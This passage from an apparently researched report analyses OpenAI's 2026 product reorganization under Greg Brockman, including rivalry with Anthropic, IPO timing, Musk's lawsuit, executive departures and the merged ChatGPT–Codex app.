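When Kantrowitz asked Brockman in the spring what Anthropic had seen earlier than OpenAI, Brockman said that OpenAI had always led in programming competitions but had invested too little in "last mile" usability. Competition problems come with clear instructions and a correct answer, whereas a working company's code may fill thousands of files, with undocumented workarounds and changes that break something elsewhere. OpenAI's models had had too little exposure to such code, which Brockman said was "something that we were behind on."

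Brockman said the response began in mid-2025, when OpenAI set up a team to find the gaps. It collected new training data and built practice environments in which a model had to do realistic software work and cope with odd interruptions. He said OpenAI had "caught up" by the time of the interview, and that people who compared its product directly with competitors' tended to prefer it. He conceded that it was still weaker at building the front end, the part of a program that users see.

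His claim to have caught up is less convincing than his admission, which he had nothing to gain from making, because he gave no data to support it. Kharazian's opinion of Codex and the fast growth in its users support the claim to some extent. But Ramp's figures for April, which came out after the interview, still moved in Anthropic's favor. OpenAI may have had a comparable product by then that customers had not yet noticed.

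Brockman rejected the idea that rivals set OpenAI's direction. "You can never fixate on your competitors," he told Kantrowitz, arguing that a company that aims for its rivals' current position will get there after they have moved on. He also denied that OpenAI was leaving consumers for business, and said it was choosing applications that would strengthen one another.

Still, the plan resembled what Anthropic already had. Kantrowitz noted that Anthropic's Claude app offered both the chatbot and Claude Code, which made it a kind of super app. Brockman also said that OpenAI had learned to treat the model and the software around it as one product, instead of building the model first and the product afterward. OpenAI had good technical reasons to build a single harness, and it had also learned how much a harness mattered by losing ground to Anthropic.

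### Dresser's memo

Dresser's April memo, which The Verge obtained, set out OpenAI's second-quarter strategy for business customers. She called the market "as competitive as I have ever seen it." The memo's sharpest passages were about Anthropic, which she accused of building its story on fear and on the idea that a small elite should control AI. She wrote that Anthropic's early focus on coding had given it a head start but would become a weakness as AI spread to departments that do not write software.

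She also argued that Anthropic had made a "strategic mistake" by not securing enough compute, and that its customers were noticing slow or unavailable service. Kharazian's account of outages and limits supports this. Her argument is consistent with Brockman's complaint about scarce compute, since OpenAI could have more chips than Anthropic and still have too few for everything it wanted to do.

Her plan for keeping customers is most relevant to the reorganization. About a month before Brockman put three of OpenAI's product lines into one organization, she wrote, "We should stop thinking like a company with separate product lines." She expected better models to increase customers' use of OpenAI, which would lead them to connect it more deeply to their own systems and then buy more of its products. Each step would make OpenAI "harder to replace". She wanted Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing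 a company's agents, to become the default choice, partly because deep integration makes it harder for customers to leave.

For example, an insurer whose staff use ChatGPT only to draft letters can cancel the subscription and have everyone on Claude within days. If OpenAI's agents also save the insurer work by reading incoming claims, looking up policies and preparing payments, it has to rebuild the agents' connections to its systems, reset the permissions and test everything again before it can switch.

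Half the customers in the two companies' shared market were paying both, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to want this. Dresser's memo is the best evidence that an executive saw unified products as a way to compete. But she ran sales and did not design the new structure, and a company can sell several products together without merging the teams that make them.

### The stock listing

The idea that the planned IPO was a reason for the reorganization comes from reporters; no OpenAI executive has publicly said so. The Next Web called the new structure "IPO-facing" and argued that one platform would be easier to explain to large investors than several separate apps. In March, Axios had similarly written of the closures that expensive, unprofitable products were bound to go first ahead of a possible listing. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) added in May that investors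 would look closely at how many businesses used each company.

The argument is plausible, but merging products can also make a company harder for investors to judge. If one subscription covers ChatGPT, Codex and a browser, shareholders cannot easily tell which of them makes money. Investors already wanted a clearer picture than OpenAI's annualized figures gave them, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

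The planned listing fits the timing of the reorganization better. In May, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion. According to trend.at's *OpenAI neigt zu Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (2026), three people familiar with the discussions later told the New York Times that the company had first aimed for the third or fourth quarter. So OpenAI may have expected to face investors within months when Brockman announced the new structure.

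OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June, a week after Anthropic (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). A confidential filing lets the US markets regulator review a company's documents before the public sees them, and does not oblige the company to sell shares. OpenAI said it was announcing the filing only because it expected a leak. According to The Journal's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, the company had not decided on a date and said "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

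By 25 June OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. Unnamed sources gave different reasons for the delay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report attributing it to unsteady technology shares. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Anthropic had raised money at a $965 billion valuation in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026), so OpenAI would have been worth less than its closest rival if it had listed at its March valuation.

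Altman confirmed the delay on 11 September, telling Fortune "I would say not 2026" and calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of what was happening with AI safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Safety concerns may have decided the matter, but OpenAI had already been leaning toward a delay for eleven weeks, for reasons that sources described as financial.

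As of 4 December, OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Forlini. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) specifies the first half of the year but names no source. OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in the larger round it proposed in September. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion.

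### Facts that fit more than one explanation

The table sorts the evidence for each explanation by source. It includes compute because reporters often cited it together with the other three.

| Explanation | What executives said or wrote | What unnamed sources or unattributed reports added | What reporters inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Altman ordered a "surge" to improve ChatGPT in December | Nothing specific to the May changes | The new structure was an answer to Gemini and to Google's conference |
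| Anthropic | Brockman admitted having been behind on real codebases, and Dresser wanted customers to find OpenAI harder to replace | OpenAI moved chips to coding and business software under pressure from Anthropic | OpenAI was trying to catch up on agents |
| Scarce compute | Brockman said OpenAI could not fully supply its top two uses | Sora was losing about $1 million a day | OpenAI could not keep separate product teams |
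| Stock listing | OpenAI announced its filing, and Altman ruled out 2026 | OpenAI first aimed for the second half of 2026 | One platform would be easier to present to investors |

The end of Sora and the turn toward business customers each fit three of these explanations equally well, so neither decision helps choose between them. Ending Sora freed chips, let OpenAI put more effort into competing with Claude Code, and removed a money-losing product with copyright problems before investors could ask about it. Anthropic was winning business customers, future shareholders would look at how many of them OpenAI had, and OpenAI earns more from a chip that serves a paying company than from one that serves a free user.

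Brockman planned to bring agents to ChatGPT's whole audience despite the cost, which suggests that OpenAI feared losing the market for them. If it had only wanted to save chips, it would have kept agents for paying customers. But OpenAI also bought a talk show and kept its hardware and robotics projects, none of which made the company simpler to explain to investors.

On 19 March, OpenAI confirmed its plan to combine the products, so Ramp's April figures cannot have caused it, even though they appeared in the same week as the reorganization. Anthropic's gains over the previous year could have contributed to the decision. OpenAI also kept combining ChatGPT and Codex after it postponed the listing. A 2027 IPO would still have given it a reason to present one product, but the company evidently wanted the merger even without an imminent listing.

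## What did Elon Musk's lawsuit have to do with it?

Musk's lawsuit probably had very little to do with the reorganization. OpenAI announced the new structure between the closing arguments in the case and the start of the jury's deliberations, but no executive has connected the two, and Brockman was already running OpenAI's products when Musk asked the court to remove him. The case matters more because a win for Musk could have forced Brockman out of his job and undone the corporate structure behind OpenAI's planned stock listing.

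### From a nonprofit to a company under a nonprofit

The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 because they worried about any one person or for-profit company controlling advanced AI. Musk gave $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

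The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it by 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake then worth roughly $130 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the change on terms that kept the nonprofit in control.

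That control may mean little in practice. The boards of the Foundation and the company are identical except for one person, as Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* points out, so one is unlikely to overrule the other.

### What Musk claimed

Musk sued in 2024, about a year and a half after launching xAI, his own for-profit AI company. The jury considered three of his 26 original claims. The main one was breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a specific charitable purpose, the recipient can have a legal duty to use it only for that purpose. Musk said he had donated to OpenAI on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He also accused Altman and Brockman of unjust enrichment, meaning they had gained something it would be unfair to let them keep, and accused Microsoft of helping them breach the trust.

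In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but refused to throw out the charitable trust claim, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, had joined in the early discussions about a for-profit subsidiary, and was trying to hurt a competitor. They could also cite his conduct in February 2025, when he led a group of investors in an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI rejected. The bid is hard to reconcile with a belief that nobody should develop this technology for profit, although it does not settle what OpenAI had promised him in 2015.

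### What a win could have undone

Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. In January he had asked for more than $100 billion from the nonprofit, payable to himself, according to OpenAI's (2026) court filing objecting to the change. On 7 April he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead, and added demands that the court remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, unwind the October 2025 restructuring, and supervise any "future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction".

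OpenAI called this a "legal ambush". It argued that California law lets only a fellow director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal, and that Musk did not qualify. As OpenAI described the law, it applied more clearly to Altman's board seat than to Brockman's job, because Musk wanted Brockman removed as an officer.

If the judge had removed Brockman, OpenAI would have needed its third head of products in about two months. The merged teams would probably have survived, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's ownership and mission, and Sottiaux already ran ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Court supervision would have been a bigger problem for them. Musk's lawyers could have challenged the release of a combined ChatGPT, for instance, by arguing that it broke the founding charter. Reports from the end of the trial list Musk's demands for the money, the removals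 and the unwinding but not for supervision, so he may have dropped that demand.

Reversing the restructuring would have had the broadest consequences. Fortune (2026) noted before the trial that the restructuring had opened the way for OpenAI to raise more capital and potentially go public. Investors had since committed more than $120 billion, and a court that reversed it would have had to decide what those investors now owned. OpenAI could hardly have sold shares to the public until the court had decided.

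Up to $134 billion was at stake in the lawsuit according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), or up to $150 billion according to Michigan Public. The lower figure is more than five times OpenAI's annualized March revenue. But Microsoft would have paid some of the money, and all of it would have gone to the Foundation, which controls OpenAI.

None of these orders would have followed automatically from a verdict for Musk. The jury was only advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers had reserved the choice of remedies for herself.

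### Brockman's diary and his $30 billion

Brockman was a defendant, and his private notes from 2017, which Musk's side called a diary, were among the strongest evidence against him. That September, while the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the others' ability to choose and "the economics".

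According to Fortune (2026), Brockman and Altman assured Musk at a meeting on 6 November 2017 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Afterward Brockman wrote in his notes "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and considered where things might stand three months later. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in her January order sending the case to trial.

Musk's lawyers used the notes to argue that Brockman and Altman had misled him and wanted to get rich. Donors usually have little say over a gift after making it, but Fortune explains that they may have a case if someone lied to them when they gave. By that standard, the November entry could help Musk only with money he gave after the meeting. The jury did not have to decide this, because the two fraud claims still in the case in early April were not among the three it considered.

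OpenAI's defense presented the notes as part of a fight over control. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI "under the control of any one person", which fits Brockman's wish to get away from Musk. Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury there was no evidence that the company's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

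The November entry is awkward for Eddy's argument. Brockman was evidently worried about telling Musk that they were committed, which suggests the subject had come up and he saw a risk that the statement would prove false. But the entry does not show that he and Altman had already decided to create a for-profit company, and people write things in private notes that they would not defend as a considered plan. The question about $1 billion shows that Brockman was thinking about money, but not that it determined what he did.

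Brockman began testifying on Monday, 4 May, and disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. That is about 3.5 percent of the company at its $852 billion valuation. He said he had not invested any of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). Altman has said publicly that he owns no stake.

Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, asked why Brockman had not given most of this to the Foundation. The amount was $29 billion, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), and giving it up would have left Brockman with the $1 billion mentioned in his notes. OpenAI had pointed out that the Foundation was already one of the best-funded nonprofits ever. Molo responded by telling the jury that a robber who takes $1 million from a bank can't defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind.

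Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion on paper, based on what private investors had paid for shares. It gave him a large personal interest in the products he was about to take over permanently, since a 10 percent rise in OpenAI's valuation would make him about $3 billion richer. But he had the same interest while he was building data centers, so it does not explain why he moved to products.

### Where the trial stood on 15 May

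OpenAI announced the reorganization on Friday, 15 May, the day after closing arguments ended in the trial. The jury was not due to start deliberating until Monday, 18 May, so there was no verdict yet, and both Altman and Brockman could still have lost their posts. Accounts of the reorganization disagree about where the trial stood that week. The trial dates here come from Bloomberg's report on the closing arguments, published the evening they ended.

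| Date in 2026 | Musk's case | OpenAI's products |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trial already scheduled | OpenAI confirms the super app, with Brockman overseeing the overhaul |
| 3 April | | Brockman fills in for Simo |
| 7 April | Musk asks the court to remove Altman and Brockman | |
| 27 April | Jury selection | |
| 4 May | Brockman begins two days of testimony | |
| 14 May | Closing arguments | |
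| 15 May | Jury has not begun deliberating | Brockman's role becomes permanent |
| 18 May | Verdict and dismissal | |
| 19 May | Musk has announced that he will appeal | |

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 on Monday morning, and by 10:23 the judge had a note saying it had reached a verdict. She was already holding a hearing on remedies, which the verdict cut short. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* incorrectly gives the day as Sunday.

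All nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Under the statute of limitations, his deadline depended on when he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of. The American Bazaar (2026) gives the cutoff dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first date is exactly three years before Musk filed his federal suit, and the second is exactly two years before.

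According to Snappr News' *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk had described a slow realization in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. His main claim would have been in time if the jurors had accepted that he learned of the breach only then, but they concluded that he had known enough earlier. Musk had discussed the idea of a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, and OpenAI created one in 2019.

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise or whether Brockman had enriched himself unfairly. "The whole thing ended on a calendar," James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters. He added that the worst evidence about OpenAI's governance would stay on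 the public record despite the company's win.

Musk also called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). But appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one. A party also normally can't appeal until the whole case ends, and some of the other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still undecided. Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal sooner.

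It is unclear whether Musk had filed the appeal by early December 2026. An appeal that reached the Ninth Circuit in July was in a different lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If Musk won his own appeal, he would most likely get a new trial rather than the orders he had asked for.

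### Cause, background or coincidence?

Nobody has produced evidence that the lawsuit caused the reorganization. The published parts of Brockman's memo are about agents and product focus, and OpenAI's statements that day were about his duties and Simo's leave. The timing also makes a link less likely, since Brockman was already running the products when Musk asked for his removal.

The trial was, if anything, a reason to wait. OpenAI gave Brockman a larger permanent job on 15 May, knowing it might have to replace him within weeks if the judge ruled for Musk. The company may have been confident of winning, or may have thought six weeks of temporary leadership was long enough.

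The trial could still have affected the date. Brockman was in court on 30 April and testified for two days the following week, so he may not have had time to settle a new structure until the lawyers had finished. Google's developer conference, the week after the announcement, may also have been a reason not to wait longer. Both explanations are guesses, and the date could equally be a coincidence.

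OpenAI's need for money is part of the background to both the lawsuit and the reorganization. It led the founders to create the for-profit arm that Musk sued over, and OpenAI was still short of compute in 2026, which was one of Brockman's reasons for narrowing its work. OpenAI also planned to raise money through a stock market listing, which required a corporate structure that no court was about to dismantle. It filed for the listing confidentially three weeks after the verdict. The dismissal removed an obstacle to that filing, but it came three days after the reorganization and so could not have influenced it.

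## How did Brockman's authority grow after May?

By the end of August 2026, Brockman was running most of OpenAI's daily business. He had run products and data centers since May, taken over sales in July, and chosen a new head of sales in August. He still reported to Altman, and no published account puts research under Brockman. He decided on some of the departures that widened his role, but not all of them, including Simo's.

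Brockman rose quickly. In November 2025, Palazzolo and Muppidi's *OpenAI*, an organization chart of more than 30 powerful people at the company, did not place him directly at the top.

### Zoph and Simo leave

Barret Zoph was the first senior business executive to leave after the reorganization. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that he answered directly to Simo when he returned to OpenAI in January. *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026) reported that he was head of enterprise AI sales when he left in June. By then Simo had been on leave for two months and Turley had taken over products for particular industries, so Zoph had lost his boss and perhaps part of his job. It is unclear whether either change led him to leave.

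Simo announced on 9 July that she was stepping down because of her chronic illness, but she stayed on as an adviser. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), based on a CNBC report, explains that Brockman had handled products since April and would continue to do so. Its headline and other news reports on 10 July said that he was taking over OpenAI's products, which seems to contradict his permanent appointment in May.

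Simo kept her title after the May appointment and might still have returned, but she then resigned. OpenAI did not plan to replace her, and CNBC called Brockman the "new second-in-command".

Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman took over the revenue organization, including sales, in early July, after Simo left. This fits Simo's memo to staff, which divided her responsibilities among Brockman, Friar and Kwon, according to Bloomberg's account, relayed by PYMNTS. In April, Friar, Kwon and Dresser had covered the business side. Dresser was still chief revenue officer in July, so she had most likely begun reporting to Brockman.

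### A new head of sales

Two more executives left in the second week of August. Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, announced that he was leaving after eight years to "start something new", according to Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said that Dali Rajic would replace Dresser. Rajic had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google owns.

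When Dresser left, Brockman took on some of the duties she had taken over from Lightcap, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*, an August podcast with its reporter Hayden Field.

Dresser, who had been in the job for about eight months, wrote on LinkedIn that she had made the "difficult decision to leave" to pursue other opportunities, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*. In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported instead that Brockman phoned her in August to say her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. The later account is more convincing because departing executives often describe a dismissal as their own choice, and OpenAI named her successor when it announced her exit.

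Brockman also decided to hire her replacement, Rajic, after the investor Josh Kushner introduced him to OpenAI, according to Fortune. OpenAI quoted Brockman, not Altman, in its announcement and said it had partnered with Chad Peets and RPT Partners to help build the sales team.

Former colleagues told Fortune that Rajic treats selling as more of a science than an art. He follows MEDDPICC, a 1996 method for selling to large companies. Before counting on a deal, salespeople must establish facts such as who controls the customer's budget, how the customer will decide and which competitors are bidding. This fits Brockman's stated goal of having Rajic turn OpenAI's experience into "repeatable execution".

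Rajic started on 24 August and quickly brought in people he knew. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*, reports that McCarthy had worked for Rajic at the software company AppDynamics. McCarthy had been head of revenue at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and joined SpaceX when it bought Cursor in August. His job at OpenAI was new. Rajic also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake, according to Forlini's source.

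Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas under Dresser, resigned a week after Dresser left, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. Voss had been at OpenAI for five months and, like Dresser, had come from Slack.

### The data center team

Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, reported directly to Brockman until the summer, when Brockman had him report instead to Sachin Katti, a vice president who had taken over the infrastructure group. Malone left in August after 17 months. OpenAI confirmed his exit but gave no reason, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

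Three people now share Malone's work. Uday Ruddarraju leads the data center team, Brent Mayo runs construction and delivery, and Spas Lazarov oversees engineering. OpenAI also appointed a chief technology officer for computing capacity but did not disclose the name. Meanwhile, the company was reportedly reviving plans to lease whole data centers instead of building them, which would require more negotiating and less construction.

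智东西 reported that three leaders of the Stargate project, Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, had already left for Meta by July. These losses matter because OpenAI's access to chips is one of its main advantages over Anthropic. Even so, the infrastructure and product teams both reported to Brockman in late August, according to *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. He also had products and sales to run, so he had good reason to hand the daily infrastructure work to Katti.

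### What Brockman controlled by autumn

The Verge's August article *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now* says Brockman "quietly amassed power" during the year. Sottiaux made the same point more lightly that month, telling TechCrunch in an interview that he likes to say everyone reports to Greg in the end.

Field went further on the podcast, saying that OpenAI had four arms, all under Brockman's control. But the units she listed are largely those of the May reorganization. They cover products and their supporting systems, and leave out research, finance and government relations. The table gives a fuller breakdown.

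| Area | Leader | Under Brockman by autumn 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Sottiaux | Yes |
| Products for particular industries | Turley, since May | Yes |
| Health, shopping and personal finance | Alexander | Yes |
| Core infrastructure, advertising and growth | Raji, since May | Yes |
| Sales | Rajic | Yes, since July |
| Data centers | Katti | Yes |
| Finance | Friar | Unclear |
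| Strategy and government relations | Kwon | Unclear |
| Research | Chen, as of March | No published account says so |
| Stock listing and long-term direction | Altman | No |

Of the four product leaders, Sottiaux had the clearest role. In August, TechCrunch described him as head of OpenAI's API and apps. Field placed ChatGPT in the consumer unit, which conflicts with both TechCrunch's description and the May plan. Alexander still led the consumer areas in August. Turley and Raji received less coverage. Neither is among the departures listed on the podcast, but it is unclear whether they held the same jobs in December.

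Friar's position may have weakened. In July, 智东西 reported that she had less influence over important financial decisions and that OpenAI had left her out of some key meetings. Even so, she was the executive who told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner.

Altman kept the title of chief executive, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Brockman answered only to him. Field attributes this arrangement to Altman's preference for long-term questions over daily operations and his trust in Brockman, who sided with him against the board in 2023. Axios reports that Brockman promoted Joy Jiao, a staff member since 2022, to lead life sciences with a focus on research. Brockman's influence may therefore extend somewhat into research, which Altman had kept under his own oversight.

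The board can still dismiss Altman, and a new chief executive could take away any of Brockman's duties. It is less clear that the board would challenge either of them. Field said that Altman "cleaned out the board" after 2023 and now had supporters around him.

OpenAI's employees were a more immediate limit on Brockman's authority, at least on politics. Brockman and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees raised the company's links to the group at a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back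 down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the politics around that post. The episode shows that staff could restrain Brockman on an issue that affected the company's reputation, but it is weaker evidence that they could block a product decision or an appointment.

### Strategy or instability?

Counts of senior departures vary with who is considered senior. 智东西 counted at least 11 between April and mid-July. Business Insider counted 13 in 2026 by 21 August, which made Malone the fourteenth. The Next Web counted seven departures or replacements since April, according to TechRadar. The totals include several heads of safety and ethics.

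Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* presents the changes as mostly deliberate. One source called Brockman "a founder in founder mode", a Silicon Valley phrase for a founder who gets involved at every level instead of working only through senior managers. Another described the exits as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Parekh likewise thought OpenAI was changing from a research lab with celebrity executives into a business with one operator.

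Brockman publicly defended the turnover as normal. He told CNBC that OpenAI had been through eras with different sets of leaders, and that "I'm constant, Sam is a constant." He told the Wall Street Journal that because of the attention on OpenAI, "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise." His defense is hard to reconcile with the account from Axios' sources, who described a long-overdue purge.

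Critics accept that companies often change executives before a stock listing. But people who study listings told Field that unusually many top executives had left OpenAI in a short time, which looks bad to investors. Field added that frequent reorganizations hurt productivity because employees keep getting new managers and teams.

The cases divide between the two readings. Dresser's exit was planned, and so apparently was the breakup of Malone's job. Simo's departure was unplanned and due to her health. Lightcap's case could fit either reading, since OpenAI had already moved him aside but he also wanted to start something of his own. Saving on salaries, which Field and Parekh both mention, explains little. OpenAI hired a successor for Dresser and created a new post for McCarthy, and executive pay is small next to the roughly $600 billion that the company reportedly aims to spend on compute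 by 2030.

Even the strategic reading is not very flattering to OpenAI. Zoph and Voss lasted five months, Dresser eight and Simo eleven. If they were weak leaders, the company had chosen badly several times within a year. The evidence against Dresser is also mixed. Axios reported that annualized revenue from business customers rose 32 percent in July, her last full month in charge. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, credits much of OpenAI's growth that summer to GPT-5.6, a model priced well below Anthropic's best. If that is right, the rise is weak evidence about her performance either way.

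The concern about OpenAI's dependence on Brockman is harder to dismiss. He now has to divide limited money and chips among products with very different needs, and Field expects conflict because Brockman cannot satisfy everyone. Brockman also has a mixed record as a manager. OpenAI relieved him of most management duties in 2019, and Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* portrays him as disruptive afterward, according to Сизов. He told Thompson in September that he has since learned to help a team make progress without writing the code himself. It is unclear who would fill in if he took leave, as he did in 2024 and Simo did in April.

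The best evidence for which reading is right will be how long Brockman's own picks stay. If the departures were a one-time clearing, they should slow down now that he has chosen his team, but if OpenAI wears its executives out, the new ones will leave too. A source quoted by Garfinkle (2026) called it an open question whether Rajic would still be there in 12 or 18 months or would burn out like many others at OpenAI. The 12-month mark is August 2027, and by early December Rajic had been in the job for just over three months.

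Sales figures are a less reliable test because they also depend on models and prices. In mid-September, businesses were spending more on OpenAI's new Astra model than on Anthropic's Fable, according to Ramp data cited by Forlini, but Rajic had started only three weeks earlier. OpenAI's public filing for its stock listing should be more useful for judging the company's dependence on individuals, because companies must name their executive officers in such filings and describe their main risks, which often include losing particular people.

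## What did the merged product organization deliver?

On 9 July 2026, eight weeks after the reorganization, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for office work, and a desktop app that combined ChatGPT with Codex. By October more than 40 million people a week were using Codex or Work. Revenue rose by almost half from the second quarter to the third, but by the end of November it had been roughly flat for two months. The new structure probably helped OpenAI finish the app, but revenue depended more on new models and lower prices, which came in the same months.

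### A Codex app named ChatGPT

The first releases still carried the Codex name. On 2 June, OpenAI promised to combine Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas within weeks, according to 钛媒体's *Codex与ChatGPT合并，编程工具大洗牌开始了*. That day OpenAI added Codex plugins for six kinds of work, including sales, product design and investment banking. It also introduced Sites, which turns documents or spreadsheets into an interactive website, and annotations, which let a user select one chart or paragraph and ask for changes to only that part.

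The merger followed on 9 July, the day Simo stepped down. Codex app users got the new ChatGPT desktop app through a normal update. OpenAI renamed the old ChatGPT desktop app "ChatGPT Classic", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). The new app had separate modes for Chat, Work and Codex. In October the Mac version's system identifier was still "com.openai.codex", according to Dan Shipper's history of Codex for the technology outlet Every, as summarized in 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

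Some of the engineering was done well before the reorganization. After Sottiaux took over Codex in 2025, he rewrote the agent and separated the terminal window from the part that reads files and runs commands, so that part could later run in other apps, including ChatGPT.

### What people could do with it

The saleswoman with the Chicago expense report no longer has to move her information between products. She connects her email and calendar through plugins, gives Work access to the folder of receipts and asks for a finished report. The agent divides the job into steps and fills in the spreadsheet. If her company collects expenses on a website, the agent can open it in the app's built-in browser. In programs without a plugin, the agent can click and type for her using a feature called Computer Use. She can also schedule the task to run monthly or when a certain event occurs.

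OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that Work can stay with a project for hours. Users decide what it may access and which actions need their approval. Codex's auto-review feature also covers Work.

Experienced Codex users could already do much of this. OpenAI wrote in the same post that more than a million of Codex's five million weekly users used it for work outside software development. The change was larger for people who knew only ChatGPT and would never have installed a programming tool.

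Programmers could also now work across several code repositories in one project, review proposed changes in a sidebar and edit code directly in the app, according to the release notes published by 9to5Mac. Direct editing partly reversed an early design decision. According to 新浪科技, the Codex app's designers had left out a code editor because they expected users to demand every feature of a full one.

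### What was still missing

OpenAI began withdrawing Atlas instead of making it part of the app as a full browser. James Sun, who had worked on Atlas, gave 9 August as the target date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, less than ten months after the browser's release. As replacements, OpenAI offered the browser built into the desktop app and an extension that puts ChatGPT in the sidebar of Google's Chrome. These are enough for an agent that needs to visit websites, but anyone who used Atlas for everyday browsing had to find another browser.

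The single experience Brockman had promised in May was also incomplete. Users still had to choose a mode. Work and Codex drew on a shared allowance for agents, while ordinary chats counted separately. The launch also did not include the single subscription tier that The Next Web had expected.

Access to Work also depended on the user's plan and device. Free users could try it in the desktop app, but on the web and on phones OpenAI released it first to the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, then to Plus and Business. Free users who had ChatGPT only on a phone therefore got no agent at launch, which left OpenAI well short of bringing agents to its whole audience, most of whom don't pay.

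OpenAI called the release a "first step towards a broader vision for ChatGPT". It kept adding connections, including plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar in late October. In November, ChatGPT Wallet gave agents a way to pay.

The API changed less. GPT-5.6, the model behind Work, reached the API on the same day as ChatGPT and Codex. But outside developers lost the Sora API in September, and OpenAI announced no equivalent of the new app for them at launch.

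### The July rush

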